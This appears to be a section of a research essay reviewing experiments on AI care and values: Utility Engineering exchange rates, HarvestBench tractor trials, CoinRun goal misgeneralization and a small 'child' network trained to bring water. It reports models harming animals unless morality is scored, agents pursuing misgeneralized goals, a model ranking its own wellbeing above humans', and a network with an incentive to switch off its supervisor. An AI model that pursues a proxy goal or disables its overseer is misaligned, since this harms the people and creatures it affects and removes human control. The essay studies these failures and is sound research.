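The experiments with euphorics measure stated preferences. They show exaggeration, and when a model chooses a euphoric over a human life, they show something like displacement, though only in answers to hypothetical questions. They come closer than any other experiment here to Habryka's idealised human, because the text collects signs of human happiness but contains nobody to help. However, the researchers searched for these inputs, and the models were choosing what they preferred, not whom to look after. Nobody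 has shown that a model would look for such inputs without prompting and neglect people as a result.

Exaggerated stimuli can have an even clearer effect on a plain scoring function. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) describes an image optimised for a network that predicts brain activity. The network's predicted response in a face-sensitive region was about four times as strong for this image as for a portrait photograph. The comparison was fairly careful, since the photograph had the same size, greyscale format and number of frames. By contrast, the striped red rod only doubled the pecking of gull chicks. According to the paper, though, the network does not treat the image as a face "in any everyday sense".

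Images optimised to appeal to a model can also appeal to people. *Visual Persuasion* (2026) reports on images edited to sway models that process both pictures and text. People were also much more likely to choose the optimised images than the originals, but they clearly preferred the final images to images edited only once for just one of the three methods. How strange an optimised image looks seems to depend on what the search can change. People liked the results when the search edited existing pictures, whereas free control over every pixel produced noise.

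### Exchange rates between lives

The method behind the euphorics builds on Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, who asked 23 language models to choose between descriptions of possible states of the world. A model had to answer "A" or "B" and nothing else. The researchers repeated the questions with the order reversed, then gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is then

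P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. Equal averages give 50 per cent, and a gap as large as the denominator gives 84 per cent. The largest models were quite consistent. In fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples did they prefer x to y, y to z and z to x.

Mazeika and colleagues also worked out how many lives of one kind a model would exchange for lives of another kind. Their best-known finding is that GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American ones. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. If GPT-4o would act in line with these answers, they would be a form of displacement and would suggest that it had learned to favour its own kind.

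The exact rates are fragile because of how the calculation works. It assumes that the value of N lives rises with the logarithm of N, as a ln N + b. If a is the same for both countries, one life from the first is worth

N = exp((b₁ − b₂)/a)

lives from the second. With a at 0.5, a gap of 1.15 between b₁ and b₂ gives an exchange rate of ten to one, while a gap of 0.8 gives about five to one. A modest change in the answers can therefore halve the rate.

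The wording of the question is also a problem. It presents each option as an "observation" and asks which "implied" state of the world the model prefers, so the answer may partly reflect what else the model infers from the observation. The model also can't answer that the lives are equally valuable. Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticised this restriction in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), and reported that allowing a neutral answer greatly changed the results. A model that is nearly indifferent may still lean slightly one way whenever it has to choose, and the formula can turn that lean into a large difference in how much the model appears to value each life.

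A model's stated values can also differ from those implied by its choices in detailed cases. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to rank 16 values, then inferred a second ranking from their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. The two rankings were slightly negatively correlated for both models (−0.12 and −0.32). Both models ranked privacy 14th when asked directly, but it came first in their choices. The rank of care varied widely between developers, from the top three for Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 to tenth and eleventh for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one dilemma, a student's essay hints at trouble at home, but the AI is instructed to mark only the technique. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3 reported the concern, while GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not.

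The models' choices were more consistent than their direct answers, which makes the choices better evidence. But the models were still responding to written stories, mostly about what an AI should do, and they lost nothing by choosing either way.

### Animals in the path of a tractor

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models will use extra fuel to spare an animal. Nine models each drove two tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal stood in the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go round it, which usually took 2 units of fuel. It could also leave the pasture, which took more. The tractors had enough fuel to finish the harvest without killing anything. The penalty for hitting a rock was 10 units, and every model avoided nearly all the rocks, so misunderstanding the controls does not explain the animal deaths.

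One version of the instructions told the models that they would be scored on crops, teamwork and "morality", without defining the last term. The other version left out the moral criterion and the related wording. Both versions told the models to act as though the work were real. Neither mentioned animals, but the list of what was in the field did.

| Model | Animals driven over, morality scored | Animals driven over, morality not mentioned |
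|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.9% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.4% | 100.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 98.4% |
| GPT-5 mini | 5.4% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 100.0% |
| Mistral Small | 88.8% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.8% |

The last two models cannot reason step by step before they answer. Reasoning also made a large difference in the other models. With the moral criterion but with reasoning switched off, Haiku 4.5 drove over 94.3 per cent of the animals it met.

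In their written reasoning, the models used the scoring rule to decide how to treat the animal. When given the criterion, DeepSeek reasoned that a moral agent would not deliberately harm an animal. Without it, DeepSeek considered that it might be supposed to avoid animals, but found no penalty in the instructions and drove over the pig. When Brazilek and colleagues told two of the models that the treatment of animals was part of the score, both killed fewer than 1 per cent of the animals.

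This looks like concern for approval, but the moral wording may instead have prompted the models to treat the pig as real. Without that wording, treating it as fictional would not be a mistake, because the pig is only a word in a game. Brazilek and colleagues also leave open whether the models spared animals to score well or because the criterion reminded them that consequences matter. Either way, cue-triggered care would have produced similar responses to the same pig under both sets of instructions, and the models' responses differed.

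The moral criterion did not always produce concern for animals in particular. GPT-5.6 Sol flattened 99 per cent of the hay bales without the criterion and spared 99 per cent with it, so it seems to have become cautious about damage of any kind. The criterion made no significant difference to how much corn the models stole from a neighbour's field. The game set out the choice explicitly when a tractor met an animal, but not when the models chose which field to harvest.

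All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, by 0.6 to 24.5 percentage points, and killed boars more often than pigs. Brazilek and colleagues suspect the models were protecting the farmer's property, although some of the wild animals might also count as pests. An earlier study of models' writing, which they cite, found the reverse: models were more willing to justify harming farmed animals. If the property explanation is right, the models' concern attached to property, a category that only partly overlaps with "animal". This is the error expected of concept-mediated care with the wrong concept.

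The results also depended on wording that had nothing to do with morality. When Brazilek and colleagues removed a four-point section about how to drive from the instructions, Claude Sonnet 5's kill rate fell from 17.8 to about 3 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 38.7 to about 4 per cent. Replacing the section with a passage of the same length about things like the weather did not restore Gemini's higher rate. Removing any one line made little difference, and the researchers could not explain why the whole section mattered so much.

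*Assert, don't describe* (2026) examines which features of training text shift a model's reasoning about animal welfare. Moral vocabulary, firm assertions and emotional words strengthened the model's concern, while hedging and concrete sensory description weakened it. The results cover only the model's output, but they suggest that such concern depends on training text that states a position, and not just on details that might make a human reader feel sorry for the animal.

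HarvestBench comes closer to testing care than the questions about lives do, because sparing an animal usually used extra fuel. But the amount was small, and no tractor ever ran out. About 22 per cent of the detours required no extra fuel, and some models still drove over the animal in those cases, so saving fuel cannot fully explain why they did it.

### A coin at the end of the level

HarvestBench varied the prompt without changing the trained model. The older CoinRun experiment tested what a system learns when two goals fit its training equally well. CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully and ran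 to the right-hand end, often ignoring the coin on the way.

Training had rewarded "get the coin" and "go to the end" identically. The agent remained capable but pursued the wrong goal, as expected when the training examples don't distinguish between two goals. Placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the mistake much less common. The experiment tested a learned goal in a small game, with no recipient who could benefit or be harmed.

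Karim Abdel Sadek and colleagues addressed this problem in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) with training methods that look for levels with high regret, meaning a large gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. Suppose that one training level in a thousand puts the coin somewhere other than the end. An agent that always runs to the end fails only on that level, so its average score is 0.1 per cent below perfect, and training that maximises the average gains little by correcting it. But regret on that level is as large as it can be, so the regret-based methods give the agent much more practice on levels of that kind.

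An agent that truly minimised its worst-case regret provably could not make this mistake. In small grid worlds, the practical methods were more resistant to it than ordinary training but did not always prevent it. The approach needs someone to define the right score on the unusual levels. That is easy when the goal is to reach a coin, but raters who mistake approval for welfare would give the wrong score in the cases that matter.

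### A network trained to bring water

In a preprint dated November 2026, Balogh supplied the right answers by hand and tested whether a network would keep them. He explored Hinton's proposal in a simulated world small enough to check exhaustively. People become thirsty and ask for water, and a network called the child has two steps in which to bring it. Sometimes the water is poisoned, and the child has to replace it first. The child can also earn a reward by working on its own task. Another network, called the mother, judges the child's actions during training and is then removed.

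The child learns to score how acceptable each action is, taking into account what the action makes possible later. The best actions score 1, those that lead to a missed request score 0.2, and poisoning someone scores 0. A veto then blocks any action that scores below 0.5 if a better one is available. Balogh shows why a penalty for causing harm would not be enough. The child gets a reward of 3 when it is thanked for bringing water, so if the penalty is c, it will prefer to cause harm once the reward for its own task exceeds 3 + c. A penalty of 100 fails when that reward exceeds 103.

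In the main test, the child trained with two people and then, without its mother, entered a world with four. Balogh raised the reward for the child's own task from 2 to 60 while it kept learning. In all five runs, the veto blocked every action it should have, and harm stayed at the unavoidable minimum. In a second world, where the child chose what to say, it completed 270 conversations without a harmful word.

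Balogh also mixed in a false signal that rated every action as fine. If that signal has weight f, the score of a missed request becomes 0.2(1 − f) + f, which reaches 0.5 when f is 0.375. As predicted, the protection held for all 1,500 steps when f was 0.35 and failed after 27 steps when f was 0.40. OpenAI's thumbs-up reward was loosely similar, since it added a source that rated some harmful answers as good.

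The child did not protect its supervisor. In a version where it could switch the mother off, it had an incentive to do so whenever the reward for bringing water was less than about 82 per cent of the reward for its own task.

This setup is very different from a language model. Balogh specified in advance what counts as harm, gave the child a correct model of what each action leads to, and sorted every situation and action into 27 roles. The experiment therefore tests whether a network preserves a judgement its designer supplied, not whether training would lead a network to care about the right beings.

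An earlier version of the child did make that kind of mistake. It had learned to help people called Anna and Béla, but it failed a newcomer called Cili in a quarter to a third of cases. Networks trained on random code names failed even after practice with ten people. Balogh solved the problem by designing the network to process every person in the same way, but the network did not discover this rule itself.
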